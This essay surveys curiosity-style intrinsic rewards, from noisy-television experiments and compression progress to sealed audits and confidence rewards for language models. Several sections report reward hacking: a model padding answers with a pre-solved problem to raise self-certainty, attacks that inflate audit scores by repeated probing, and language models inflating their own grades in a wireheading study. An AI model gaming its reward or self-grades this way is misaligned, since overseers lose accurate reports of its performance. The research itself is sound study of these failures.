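At first, the agent mostly moved about, and the world model's error fell as the model learned the effects of the agent's movements. The error then rose because the agent had started to seek out objects, whose behaviour was harder to predict. Eventually, the agent had an object within reach in about 61% of frames, compared with 0.4% for an agent that acted at random but whose world model learned in the same way. When the room contained two objects, agents that predicted their errors 40 steps ahead learned to bring both objects together, while those that predicted only 5 steps ahead did not. The curious agent's visual features were also more useful for telling 16 kinds of object apart, with an accuracy of 28.5% compared with the random agent's 12.3%.

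These results show that predicting one's own errors can produce organised play. The experiments didn't test whether an agent needs a self-model for this, because they included no curious agent without one. The researchers compared their agent only with agents that acted at random or had an untrained visual system.

The self-model represents something about the agent before it acts, which the model-free agent can't do. But it predicts the world model's error, which can come from chance as well as ignorance. Suppose the world model predicts the next observation and we measure its error in bits. Over the next five steps, a perfect self-model would predict a total error of 5 bits in Room B and 1 bit in Room C, so the agent would favour the coin. Haber and colleagues recognise the problem. For example, an object pressed straight into the floor doesn't move, so the world model can't infer how hard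 the agent pushed, however much it learns. They tried the same kind of filter as Pathak and colleagues, but weren't sure it fully solved the problem.

All of these agents differ from a person who wants one particular answer. Ady, Günther and colleagues (2022), in *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning*, point out that an intrinsic reward encourages an agent to return to the situation where it got the reward. By contrast, someone who wonders what is written on the far side of a mug turns it round instead of staring at the near side, and loses interest once she has read the writing. Psychologists call this "specific curiosity". It is directed at something the person knows she doesn't know, stops when she finds the answer, and leaves her more inclined to seek out things that will make her curious again, for example by returning to a good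 bookshop.

Ady and colleagues built a simple agent with these properties on an 11 × 11 grid. Whenever it reached the central square, the program picked one of nine squares near the top as a target and gave the agent a temporary set of values that led it straight there. When it arrived, the program set these values back to zero. The agent also had long-term values V, which it adjusted after each move from a square x to a square x′ by a multiple of

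δ = R + γV(x′) − [V(x) + V_temp(x)]

R is the extrinsic reward, which was always zero, and γ is a discount on future value. The temporary values V_temp were zero at the target and negative elsewhere. If V_temp was −2 at a square and all the long-term values were still zero, δ was 2, so the long-term value of that square went up. The researchers ran the agent 30 times for 5,000 steps. The central square, which made the agent curious, ended up with the highest long-term value, and a trail of increasing values led to it. The targets, which satisfied the agent's curiosity, gained little, so the agent learned to return to the central square instead.

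Ady and colleagues treat specific curiosity as either on or off, whereas in Carruthers's latest account curiosity fades gradually. The on-or-off view fits someone reading a murder mystery to find out who did it better than it fits a rat getting used to a maze.

The agent doesn't represent its own ignorance. The researchers hard-coded which square would make it curious and how it would choose a target, and they say they did not try to solve the problem of how an agent could recognise a gap in its own knowledge. The target squares also contained no information. Reaching the right square ended the agent's search but did not improve its world model.

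## Whether the reward can grow while nothing true is learned

Ady and colleagues' agent got no reward for its uninformative searches. An agent rewarded for such searches could keep collecting reward indefinitely without learning anything, which would be a problem for the view that the reward is about learning.

"Nothing true is learned" is more useful as a standard if it means that the agent's model gets no better at predicting or describing its environment. Taken literally, the phrase would exclude even someone watching static on a television, who learns at every moment which dots are lit.

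### The noisy television

In their study of 54 environments, Burda and colleagues saw no agent fixate on randomness in a game, so they built a maze of nine rooms to test for it. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It started in the room furthest from the goal and got an extrinsic reward of 1 for reaching it. The agent never found the goal with that reward alone, but it typically learned to get there every time when a prediction-error reward was added.

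The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. This drastically slowed learning, both for agents using features from an inverse model and for those using features from a fixed random network. Some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if the experiment ran long enough. The study reports these results only as learning curves and doesn't quantify the slowdown.

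The television works like the coin in Room B. If each press shows one of eight equally likely channels, the agent earns log₂ 8 = 3 bits of surprise per press, even with a perfect model. Burda and colleagues point out that a perfect model's expected reward is the entropy of whatever comes next, so the agent will look for the most random thing it can find.

### Who holds the remote control

The inverse model of Pathak and colleagues can filter out a television that changes channel by itself, just as it filters out leaves in a breeze, but the filter fails once the agent holds the remote control. Inferring the button press from the change of channel requires features that distinguish one channel from another. The forward model then has to predict those features, which it can't do because the new channel is random. The filter was designed to keep whatever the agent influences, and the agent influences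 when the picture changes but not what it changes to. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) also describes inverse-model features as vulnerable to noise that depends on the agent's actions.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, measured how much a source of random observations can reduce exploration. They used a simulated car in a valley, divided its possible positions and speeds into 100 cells, and counted how many cells it visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control. Whenever it set this control above zero, the car froze and the agent saw random numbers instead of the car's position and speed. Over five runs, agents with inverse-model features visited an average of 90.9% of the cells without the extra control and 12.8% with it.

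### How well learning progress resists noise

*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) says that a curious agent should be bored both in a dark room, where everything is predictable, and in front of a screen of white noise, where nothing is. The agent can't make progress in either place, so a reward for progress should ignore the television no matter who holds the remote control, if someone can find a way to measure progress from images.

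Hou and colleagues propose a method called Learning Progress Monitoring:

1. A dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current observation o and the action a. It retrains on stored experience at regular intervals.
2. The method records the size of each prediction error as ε, the logarithm of the mean squared error.
3. A second network, the error model, learns what error to expect from the dynamics model as it was before its latest training. Its output is g(o, a).
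4. The reward is the expected old error minus the actual new one:

r = g(o, a) − ε

When the agent watches a noisy television, ε varies from picture to picture around an average that never falls. The error model learns this average, so the reward is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and averages about zero over time.

The first test used images of handwritten digits. A 0 always led to the same image, while a 1 led to a random image of a digit from 2 to 9. With Learning Progress Monitoring, the rewards for the two kinds of transition were similar from the start and both reached zero after about 150 training steps. With the Aleatoric Mapping Agent, which estimates how much of its error comes from chance and subtracts that part, the rewards took about 400 steps to reach zero and differed between the two kinds of transition until then. A third method, which rewards observations that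 are unlike earlier ones, never stopped giving higher rewards for the random images.

Hou and colleagues tested agents in a three-room maze with 2,176 reachable states, where the noise was either a wall of flickering pixels or a random photograph that appeared whenever the agent chose to do nothing. Agents with Learning Progress Monitoring visited 1,434 states with the wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than agents with any other method. Without noise, agents with the method that rewards unfamiliar observations visited the most states, 1,276.

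The results for the car are more mixed. Learning Progress Monitoring lost the least to noise, exploring 76.5% of cells without it and 67.0% with it. The next best method under noise, which rewards disagreement among several models, fell from 91.2% to 61.0%. But the standard deviation for Learning Progress Monitoring under noise was 14.6 points over only five runs, so its 6-point lead could easily be due to chance. Without noise, four other methods explored more than it did. There is good evidence that it resists noise, but weaker evidence that it explores better in general.

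Hou and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, their reward is at least as large as the information gain divided by a constant, and is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. They take this to show that the reward tracks information gain, but the inequality sets only a lower bound, so the reward could still be large when the agent learns little. The proof assumes that observations have independent, normally distributed noise of a fixed size, and the researchers say other cases are hard to analyse.

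The method can still reward an agent when the wind drops. If the leaf the agent is watching stops moving, the dynamics model's error falls below what the error model predicts, and the agent earns a reward although its dynamics model hasn't changed. The reward stops once the error model has adjusted to the lower error. If the wind then picks up, the agent loses about as much as it gained, unless it has already moved away from the leaf.

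Even information gain can reward noise if the agent's hypotheses are about the present state of the world rather than how the world works. Belikov gives the example of a fair die. Each throw takes the agent from six equally likely states to one, a gain of ln 6 nats (about 2.58 bits), however many times it has thrown the die before. The agent learns a true fact each time, which face is up, but the next throw makes it out of date.

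### Encrypting a row of zeros

At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Schmidhuber proposed that the best and most moral goal for an AI would be to keep finding better ways to compress its sensory data. He expected this goal to motivate science and art. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on AI safety, replied from the audience that it would instead motivate the AI to build devices that encrypt very regular data with random secret keys and then reveal the keys.

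Suppose such a device starts with 1,000 zeros. It picks a random 100-bit key, computes a much longer string of bits from the key, and uses that string to scramble the zeros. Without the key, the result looks like 1,000 coin flips, so the agent needs 1,000 bits to store it. The device then displays the key, which the agent stores in another 100 bits. The agent can now replace its record with the key and the instruction "a thousand zeros, encrypted with this key". If the instruction takes 20 bits, the record shrinks from 1,100 bits to 120, and the agent's reward is 980.

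The reward for a given record can't exceed the difference between its current description and the shortest possible one. The device doesn't break this rule, because a description of about 120 bits existed before the key appeared, but the agent had no way of finding it. Schmidhuber's example of a limited agent carries out 10 trillion operations per second. Even if it tested one key per operation, it would need about 4 billion years to test all 2¹⁰⁰ possible keys. Displaying the key makes the saving available at once. Each new batch of zeros creates another gap between the shortest description the agent can find and the shortest that exists, so the total reward has no limit.

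A defender of compression progress could object that only the first batch is a discovery, because by the second the agent has learned to try any key it sees on any scrambled data it has stored. In Schmidhuber's theory, the old and new compressors are tested on the same history, including the latest observation. If "the old compressor" means a general procedure for shortening records, it would find the key in that history and decrypt the second batch too, so there would be no progress to reward. If it means everything the agent had stored before the key appeared, the second batch yields a reward of 980 bits, like the first. Schmidhuber defines how interesting data are by how much shorter they become for a particular observer as its knowledge changes, which supports the second reading. On the first reading, the device would have to keep producing new kinds of puzzle for the reward to keep growing.

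On either reading, what the agent learns is true. The scrambled digits were a row of zeros, and the agent can describe them more briefly. But this knowledge has no use. Each batch has a new random key, so the key to one doesn't help with the next, and it doesn't help with anything outside the device either. Similarly, people who do sudoku find out which digit belongs in each square and never need to know it again.

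The device shows that a reward for learning need not lead to learning worth having. It doesn't show that compression progress is about something other than the agent's own learning, because the agent is still rewarded for a real improvement in its cognitive state.

Schmidhuber's 2008 paper claims less for curiosity than his talk did. It treats curiosity as an aid to solving problems that come from outside, when rewards for solving them are rare. This depends on the paper's stated assumption that, in realistic worlds, a better explanation of the past can only help an agent predict the future. An agent that can build Yudkowsky's device can make its own world unrealistic in this sense. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2011) argues more generally against simple designs that supposedly guarantee a good outcome, and recommends that an AI learn human values in detail. This objection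 is about what an agent wants, and it would apply equally to a simple goal that was entirely about the outside world.

### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

The next failure is worse, because the agent ends up with neither useful knowledge nor true beliefs. Suppose an agent that seeks information gain watches a fair coin but assumes it is biased. It thinks the probability of heads is either 0.9 or 0.1, and at first it considers these equally likely.

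The first flip lands heads. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the 0.9 hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the information gain is

0.9 log₂ (0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂ (0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

The second flip lands tails, which is equally strong evidence in the other direction. The agent goes back to 50:50, and the information gain is

0.5 log₂ (0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log₂ (0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.74 bits

The agent has earned 1.27 bits and believes exactly what it believed at the start. It would have expected then to gain at most 1 bit in total from the coin, since it was only choosing between two hypotheses.

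The same thing happens whenever the numbers of heads and tails become equal again. With a fair coin, this happens on average about 7 times in 100 flips and about 79 times in 10,000. Each time, the agent has earned at least another 1.27 bits, so its expected total over 10,000 flips is at least about 100 bits. The counts become equal less and less often, so the rate of reward falls, but the total grows without limit.

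The first reward was for a change that made the agent's predictions worse. At 50:50, the agent gives the next flip a 50% chance of landing heads, which happens to be right. After seeing heads, it gives heads a probability of

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

With a fair coin, this change in belief raises the agent's average surprise from 1 bit to 1.38 bits per flip. Information gain measures how far the agent's beliefs have moved, whether toward the truth or away from it.

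Adding the fair coin to the agent's hypotheses would solve the problem, since the agent would eventually settle on it and its gains would shrink toward zero. But a real agent, unlike the ideal one of Orseau and colleagues, isn't guaranteed to have the truth among its hypotheses.

Another possible solution is to measure information gain as the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. The first flip then earns 0.53 bits and the second earns −0.53, so returning to the starting point earns nothing overall. However, this measures only how certain the agent is. Two heads in a row would earn it 0.90 bits for becoming 98.8% sure that the coin lands heads nine times in ten, which is false. The rewards have to cancel when the agent's beliefs return to where they started, but they also have to depend on how well the model fits the world.

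### Testing the model on a sealed audit

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, describe a reward that meets both conditions. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once somebody optimises the measure.

Their reward depends on an audit, a fixed set of test questions that the agent can't choose, change or look at. Let θₜ be the agent's model after t rounds of learning, and let E(θ) be the average surprise of model θ on the audit. The reward for each round is the fall in this quantity:

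rₜ = E(θₜ₋₁) − E(θₜ)

If the model gets worse, the reward is negative. Over three rounds, the total is

[E(θ₀) − E(θ₁)] + [E(θ₁) − E(θ₂)] + [E(θ₂) − E(θ₃)] = E(θ₀) − E(θ₃)

The intermediate terms cancel, as they do in any sum of this kind, which mathematicians call a telescoping sum. After T rounds,

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T = E(θ₀) − E(θ_T)

The total reward depends only on where the model started and where it is now. If the audit consists of flips of the fair coin, the agent with the two wrong hypotheses gets a reward of −0.38 bits for the first flip and 0.38 bits for the second. Its total is 0, as it should be for an agent that has learned nothing.

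The same equation limits what an agent can earn from noise. No model's average surprise on a fair coin can be below 1 bit, a limit Mittal and Gupta call the entropy floor. An agent whose average surprise starts at 1.38 bits can therefore earn at most 0.38 bits from the coin, however long it watches.

So far, E has been the average over every question the audit could contain. In practice, the audit is a panel of n questions, and a model's score on the panel, Ê(θ), can differ from its true score. Let Δ be the largest such difference for any model the agent could reach. Then

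Ê(θ₀) ≤ E(θ₀) + Δ

Ê(θ_T) ≥ E(θ_T) − Δ

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

total reward ≤ E(θ₀) − E(θ_T) + 2Δ

The agent can therefore earn at most 2Δ more than its true improvement. This limit doesn't grow with the number of rounds, because only the first and last models matter. Mittal and Gupta checked the core of the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

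If the agent can reach N different models and the surprise on any one question is between 0 and R, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

Δ ≤ R √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

In the experiments, R was about 4.6 nats and a typical panel had 512 questions for each type of puzzle. With 1,000 possible models and a probability of 95%, 2Δ is about 0.94 nats. A panel four times as large would halve it.

### Puzzles, noise and a narrow lead

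Mittal and Gupta tested the reward on a model that learned to solve puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. Of the 32 types of puzzle, 24 had a rule to learn and 8 had random answers. At each step, an algorithm chose which type the model should practise, favouring types that had earned more reward. The researchers changed the reward but kept this algorithm the same, and ran each version 20 times for 5,000 steps.

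| What guided practice | Final accuracy | Share of practice spent on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Audit progress | 0.387 | 21.9% |
| Random network distillation | 0.371 | 25.1% |
| Intrinsic curiosity module | 0.347 | 17.9% |
| Prediction error | 0.338 | 50.4% |
| No reward, types chosen at random | 0.376 | 25.0% |
| Only learnable types allowed | 0.391 | 0% |

Prediction error did badly as a reward, as expected from the television example, and the agent spent half its practice on puzzles that had no solution. Audit progress led to the highest accuracy of any reward, but its lead over choosing at random was only 0.011, and the agent spent nearly as much time on noise. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that the lead is narrow and say that the share of practice spent on noise is the more robust difference. With the intrinsic curiosity module, the agent spent a smaller share of its practice on noise than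 with audit progress, although its accuracy was lower. The experiment is good evidence against using prediction error as a reward, but it doesn't show that audit progress is a much better guide than having no reward at all.

The theorem limits how far the reward can exceed true improvement, but it doesn't establish how quickly an agent that pursues the reward will improve.

### What the guarantee assumes

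The agent must lose reward when its model gets worse. If a designer replaces every negative reward with 0, an agent that repeatedly forgets something and relearns it earns reward each time it relearns and loses none when it forgets. When Mittal and Gupta moved a model back and forth in this way, the reward reached 1.42 with negative values set to 0. With negative values kept, it came to −0.07, which matched the model's actual change.

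The test also has to stay the same. If the agent is scored on data it has chosen itself, the test changes each round and the terms no longer cancel. In the experiments, progress was about 29 to 30 on the agent's own data and 0.72 to 0.74 on the audit, roughly 40 times less. Yudkowsky's device exploits this weakness, because every batch of encrypted zeros adds to the history that serves as the test. A sealed audit containing no encrypted zeros would give the agent no reward for the device.

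The third assumption, that Δ is small, fails if the agent can memorise the panel. A model trained directly on a panel of 24 questions appeared to improve by 2.39, but it got worse by 1.50 on fresh questions.

An agent can inflate its score without seeing the questions if it sees its scores often enough. In one small-scale attack, a program proposed changes to a model and kept track of which ones raised the score. With 8,000 attempts on a panel of 200 questions, the apparent improvement exceeded the true one by 3.24, while the calculated value of 2Δ was only 1.64. This happened in all 20 runs. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the attack found models for which the panel was less reliable than the calculation allowed for.

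Several defences kept the difference below 1.64. Using a fresh sample of questions each time reduced it to 1.37. Rounding the scores, releasing a score only once, or using the Ladder method, which reports only clear improvements, reduced it to 0. A larger panel also helped. The attack succeeded in every run with panels of up to 800 questions and in none with panels of 3,200 or more.

The audit measures the quality of the agent's probabilities, not how many questions it gets right. Mittal and Gupta adjusted a model's confidence without changing any of its answers. Its average surprise changed, but its accuracy stayed the same in all 20 runs. An agent can therefore earn audit reward just by estimating more accurately how often it is wrong, which is a real improvement but perhaps not the one its designer intended.

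### A yardstick out of the agent's reach

The guarantee comes from keeping the test out of the agent's reach, which also changes the kind of reward. By Belikov's definition, an intrinsic reward uses only what the agent observes during its lifetime, but an agent with a sealed audit never observes the questions. Someone else sets and marks its test, whereas Schmidhuber's agent sets and marks its own. Audit progress is still a reward for learning, but it is somewhat closer to a reward for success at a designer's task.

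Compression progress is about the agent's cognitive state, since the agent can earn it by reorganising its memories. Audit progress is instead about how well the agent's model fits a part of the world that someone other than the agent chooses.

In the four-room example, suppose the audit has one question per room, about what the agent will see there. At the start, the agent's surprise is 0 bits in Rooms A and D and 1 bit in Rooms B and C, for an average of 0.5. After the agent looks at the panel in Room C, the average falls to 0.25, so it gets a reward of 0.25 bits. It loses that reward if it forgets the symbol. It gets no reward in Room B, however long it stays.

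Now suppose the designer leaves Room C out of the audit. The agent can still look at the panel and learn the symbol, but it gets no reward for this. The theorem prevents the agent from earning reward for improvement that hasn't happened on the audit, but it doesn't ensure a reward for learning something true. Mittal and Gupta similarly warn that their guarantee doesn't certify that an audit covers everything its users care about. Someone has to decide in advance which facts are worth testing, and curiosity is most useful for finding the ones nobody thought to include.

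## Rewarding a language model for its own confidence

A sealed audit requires correct answers, which are expensive to collect and may not exist for the hardest problems. Since 2025, researchers have trained language models with rewards that don't require correct answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The new rewards are calculated from these probabilities and are higher when the model is more confident.

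Rewarding a language model for its own confidence is the clearest case so far of a reward for the agent's own cognitive state. A model asked for 17 × 24 gets the same reward for answering 418 as for answering 408 with equal confidence, although only 408 is correct. If we make the model less sure of its answer, the reward falls, even though the correct answer is still 408. Compression progress is also about the agent's cognitive state, but calculating it requires a record of past observations, while the formula for confidence contains no observations. The question comes from outside the model, but the reward doesn't depend on any outside check of the answer.

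In Room C, an agent with this kind of reward could become more confident by looking at the panel, but it would earn just as much by convincing itself, without looking, that the symbol is a star. In Room B, it would earn more by wrongly believing that the coin has two heads than by knowing that it is fair.

### Self-certainty

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced a method called Intuitor. Its only reward is self-certainty, which measures how far the model's predictions are from a uniform distribution U, where every token is equally likely. For a response of n tokens,

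self-certainty = (1/n) Σ D(U ‖ pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the model's distribution just before it writes token i. With a vocabulary of V tokens, each divergence is

D(U ‖ p) = −(1/V) Σ log₂ [V × p(j)]

where the sum covers every token j in the vocabulary.

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. If the model gives each a probability of 25%, the divergence is 0. If it gives one token 70% and the others 10% each, the divergence is 0.62 bits. With 97% on one token and 1% on each of the others, it is 2.99 bits. The divergence goes to infinity as the probability of any token approaches zero.

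Intuitor uses this score in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for training models on correct answers:

1. The model writes several responses to the same question.
2. Each response i gets a score uᵢ. In ordinary training, this might be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Intuitor uses self-certainty instead.
3. The algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group to calculate an advantage:

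   Aᵢ = (uᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

4. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The algorithm limits the size of each change and penalises the model for moving too far from its original version.

If three responses score 10, 12 and 14, their advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If only the first response is correct, this update makes it less likely.

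### Results against training on correct answers

Zhao and colleagues mainly used two small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. They trained each on the 7,500 problems in MATH, a mathematics dataset, with seven responses to each problem. The table gives the larger model's accuracy on two mathematics tests and two programming tests.

| Reward | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH500 (harder maths) | LiveCodeBench (writing code) | CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) |
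|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Rewarding self-certainty improved the model's mathematics nearly as much as rewarding correct answers did, and improved its programming more, although the model had trained only on mathematics. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the self-certainty reward encouraged the model to explain its reasoning before writing code. Random rewards made the model much worse, so the gains weren't simply an effect of further training.

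The smaller model improved from 9.0% to 53.0% on MATH500. Much of this improvement probably came from learning to respond properly, since the untrained model often produced repetitive nonsense when given questions in a chat format.

### Freezing the scorer

Intuitor scores responses with the model being trained, so the scorer changes after every update. Zhao and colleagues also tried using a frozen copy of the original model as the scorer. Around the 100th update, the model in training learned to add a second problem, already solved, to the end of its answer, which raised its average self-certainty. Its responses suddenly became much longer, and its accuracy collapsed. Training remained stable with the updated scorer, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that updating the scorer prevents this kind of exploitation.

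Freezing the scorer also changes what the reward is about, from the confidence of the model in training to the probabilities that a different model gives to its text. The sealed audit was useful partly because it stayed fixed, but a fixed scorer with no correct answers to check against just gives the model a fixed target to exploit.

Later experiments contradict the claim that updating the scorer prevents exploitation. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor, updating the scorer as usual. Between steps 30 and 80, the model's average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5, while its accuracy on validation problems fell from 73.4% to zero. Accuracy also fell to zero for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had improved steadily in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

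The difference may come from the training settings. Zhao and colleagues warn that Intuitor is sensitive to these, and one of their larger models improved briefly and then got worse because its learning rate was too high. Lu and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, and in another of their experiments Intuitor's accuracy fell only from 69.7% to 62.7%. Still, a single collapse with an updated scorer shows that updating the scorer doesn't always prevent collapse.

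### Entropy and majority votes

Another way to reward confidence is to penalise entropy:

r = −(1/n) Σ H(pᵢ)

For the three distributions over four tokens, this reward is −2, −1.36 and −0.24 bits. Unlike self-certainty, it can't rise above 0. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, prove that maximising this reward is equivalent to minimising the model's average entropy. They also prove that rewarding self-certainty reduces entropy in a simplified kind of model.

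Similar rewards can fail in different ways. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them on one model. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short, because each extra token multiplies that probability by at most 1. Rewarding low entropy led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly with self-certainty and majority voting.

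Zhao and colleagues also found the entropy reward less stable. Their smaller model ended up answering every question with the same character. But in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, the entropy reward raised accuracy on MATH500 from 58.7% to 70.2% after 80 updates, while self-certainty lowered it to 53.2%. Which reward works better seems to depend on the model and the training settings.

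A majority-vote reward uses the model's answers instead of its token probabilities. The model answers a question several times, and each response earns 1 if its final answer is the most common one and 0 otherwise. The votes give a rough estimate of how likely the model is to give each answer, so this reward also measures the model's own state. It works only for answers that are easy to compare, such as numbers, which usually rules out essays.

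Lu and colleagues compared the rewards on 12 tests of mathematics and science. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | No training | Self-certainty | Majority vote | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 35.6% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 43.7% | 43.8% |

Majority voting worked nearly as well as training on correct answers for all three models. However, the researchers tested each model from the point in training when its validation accuracy was highest, and someone without correct answers would not know when to stop because they couldn't measure that accuracy.

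### Why confidence can help

It seems odd that a reward containing no information about the right answer can make answers more accurate. He and colleagues explain this for majority voting. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer, and let β be the strength of the penalty for changing the model. If training fully maximised the reward minus this penalty, the new probability would be

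p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If that factor is 4, a probability of 40% rises to 73% after one update, 91% after two and 98% after three. Real updates increase the odds by less, but the probability still approaches 1 as long as the majority answer stays the same.

If the 40% answer is correct and the other 60% is divided among many wrong ones, the model's accuracy rises from 40% to nearly 100%. The model now consistently gives an answer it used to give only some of the time, but it hasn't learned a new fact. If the 40% answer is wrong, the same process eliminates any correct answers the model was giving. He and colleagues call this process "sharpening".

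Self-certainty has a similar effect. Each token has an internal score that determines its probability. As Zhang and colleagues' proof shows, raising the score of token j by a small amount changes D(U ‖ p) at a rate proportional to

p(j) − 1/V

Raising self-certainty directly therefore makes the model favour tokens that already have an above-average probability, whether or not they lead to the correct answer.

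According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), minimising entropy is informative provided that the model already gives good solutions a useful amount of probability and its confidence is correlated with correctness. Models often meet both conditions after pretraining on large amounts of text. Confidence is then a proxy for correctness, much as surprise is a proxy for knowledge in Nagel's account of curiosity.

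He and colleagues tested sharpening by training a model on one mathematics problem at a time, using 25 problems in all. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, its preferred answer stayed the same and the model became more confident in it.

But training on one problem can help with others. The researchers trained the model separately on six problems for which its most highly rewarded response was usually wrong. Even so, it went from wrong to right on two problems it hadn't trained on. Becoming more decisive can help on problems where the model's confidence is a good guide, even if it was a poor guide on the training problems.

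### When accuracy falls again

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then fell. With self-certainty as the reward, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 52.4% to 58.3% after 20 updates, then fell to 45.4% after 80. A version already trained to follow instructions got worse from the start, falling from 63.6% to 49.6%.

The early improvement was mostly a matter of finishing answers properly. On MATH500, the number of answers that were both correct and correctly formatted rose from 260 to 288 in the first 20 updates. Ignoring format, the number of correct answers actually fell from 291 to 289. After 40 updates it was 261, going by the individual counts. (The paper's text says 235, which is the number of wrong answers.)

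Before training, a model sometimes found the right answer but kept checking it until it reached the length limit. Training reduced the use of words such as "but", "wait" and "maybe", which introduce doubts or alternatives. This helped at first, but some checks are useful. In one response from late in training, a model confidently simplified 5x + 7x − 12x − 8x − 5x to −5x instead of −13x.

More checking doesn't always help, either. Lu and colleagues describe a response from late in training that repeatedly listed and verified the divisors of a number but left out 142, although it had earlier calculated 284/2 = 142. The model's self-certainty was 101.6 for this wrong response and 93.7 for its response at the best point in training.

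Some models don't show this decline. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had already been trained on a lot of mathematics, kept improving on MATH500 with self-certainty as the reward and reached 67.0% after 80 updates. He et al. found that adjusting the settings usually only delayed the decline, and their most stable version collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Collapse was less likely with small datasets, so these rewards are more useful for adapting a model to a few problems than for prolonged training.

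Lu and colleagues' method rewards a response only if the model is more confident in it than in at least three-quarters of the others. The model counts as more confident in one response than another only if that response ranks higher on at least eight of ten parts of their confidence rankings. In one comparison, accuracy peaked at 73.4% and fell only to 72.7%. This is an improvement over Intuitor, but the reward still doesn't use correct answers, and the experiments don't show how the method would perform over a much longer run.

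In creative writing, confidence rewards may lead to dull prose rather than wrong answers. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) warns that they push models towards common, formulaic text, and proposes a correction to preserve variety.

### Confidence that matches accuracy

A well-calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy, so the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. A confidence reward doesn't encourage this, because a model that is right 60% of the time gets more reward by being 99% confident than by being 60% confident.

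Zhang and colleagues describe their models as moving from underconfidence to overconfidence, but they infer this from falling entropy, the loss of words expressing doubt, and examples of careless answers. Zhao and colleagues found a benefit that seems to conflict with this. Self-certainty distinguished correct from incorrect answers more clearly after Intuitor training than after training that rewarded correct answers. Both findings can be true, because a model can be more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones and still be far too confident in both.

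Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, measured something closer to calibration. Their models wrote an answer and then a grade for it between 0 and 1. "Wireheading" means getting reward by manipulating how it is measured instead of doing the task. Two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, trained for 500 rounds on judging film reviews, simple arithmetic or summarising news articles, under three conditions:

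- In the control condition, the reward was an external score and the model wrote no grade.
- In the "honest" condition, the model graded itself, but the reward was still the external score.
- In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's own grade was the reward.

When Llama's self-grades served as its reward, its reward for summaries approached 1 while its external score stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Its self-grades for summaries averaged about 0.92 higher than the external score, and this gap was still about 0.55 when the grades didn't affect the reward.

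Comparing these two conditions gives good evidence that the reward caused much of the inflation, because everything else was the same. The 0.55 gap is harder to interpret because the external score measured how much a summary's wording overlapped with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words could score badly. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer was clear, grades that didn't affect the reward showed almost no inflation.

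A model can raise its self-grade even more easily than its self-certainty, because it only has to write "1". A model that inflates its grades may still do the task, though. Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades but still got about 75% of the answers right.

### Rewarding uncertainty instead

Other researchers reward language models for being uncertain. In *CDE* (2025), a model gets a curiosity bonus for writing sentences to which it gave a low probability. The average surprise of a response is

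−(1/n) Σ log₂ p(token i)

This reward is the negative of one of the confidence rewards that He and colleagues studied, so the two approaches push the model in opposite directions.

A confidence reward can help a model that often finds the right answer but doesn't give it consistently, while a curiosity bonus can help a model that has settled on one approach before trying others, which can happen even when it trains on correct answers. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) combines the two. It rewards consistent reasoning but adds a bonus for improbable steps, because comparing responses isn't useful once they are all alike.

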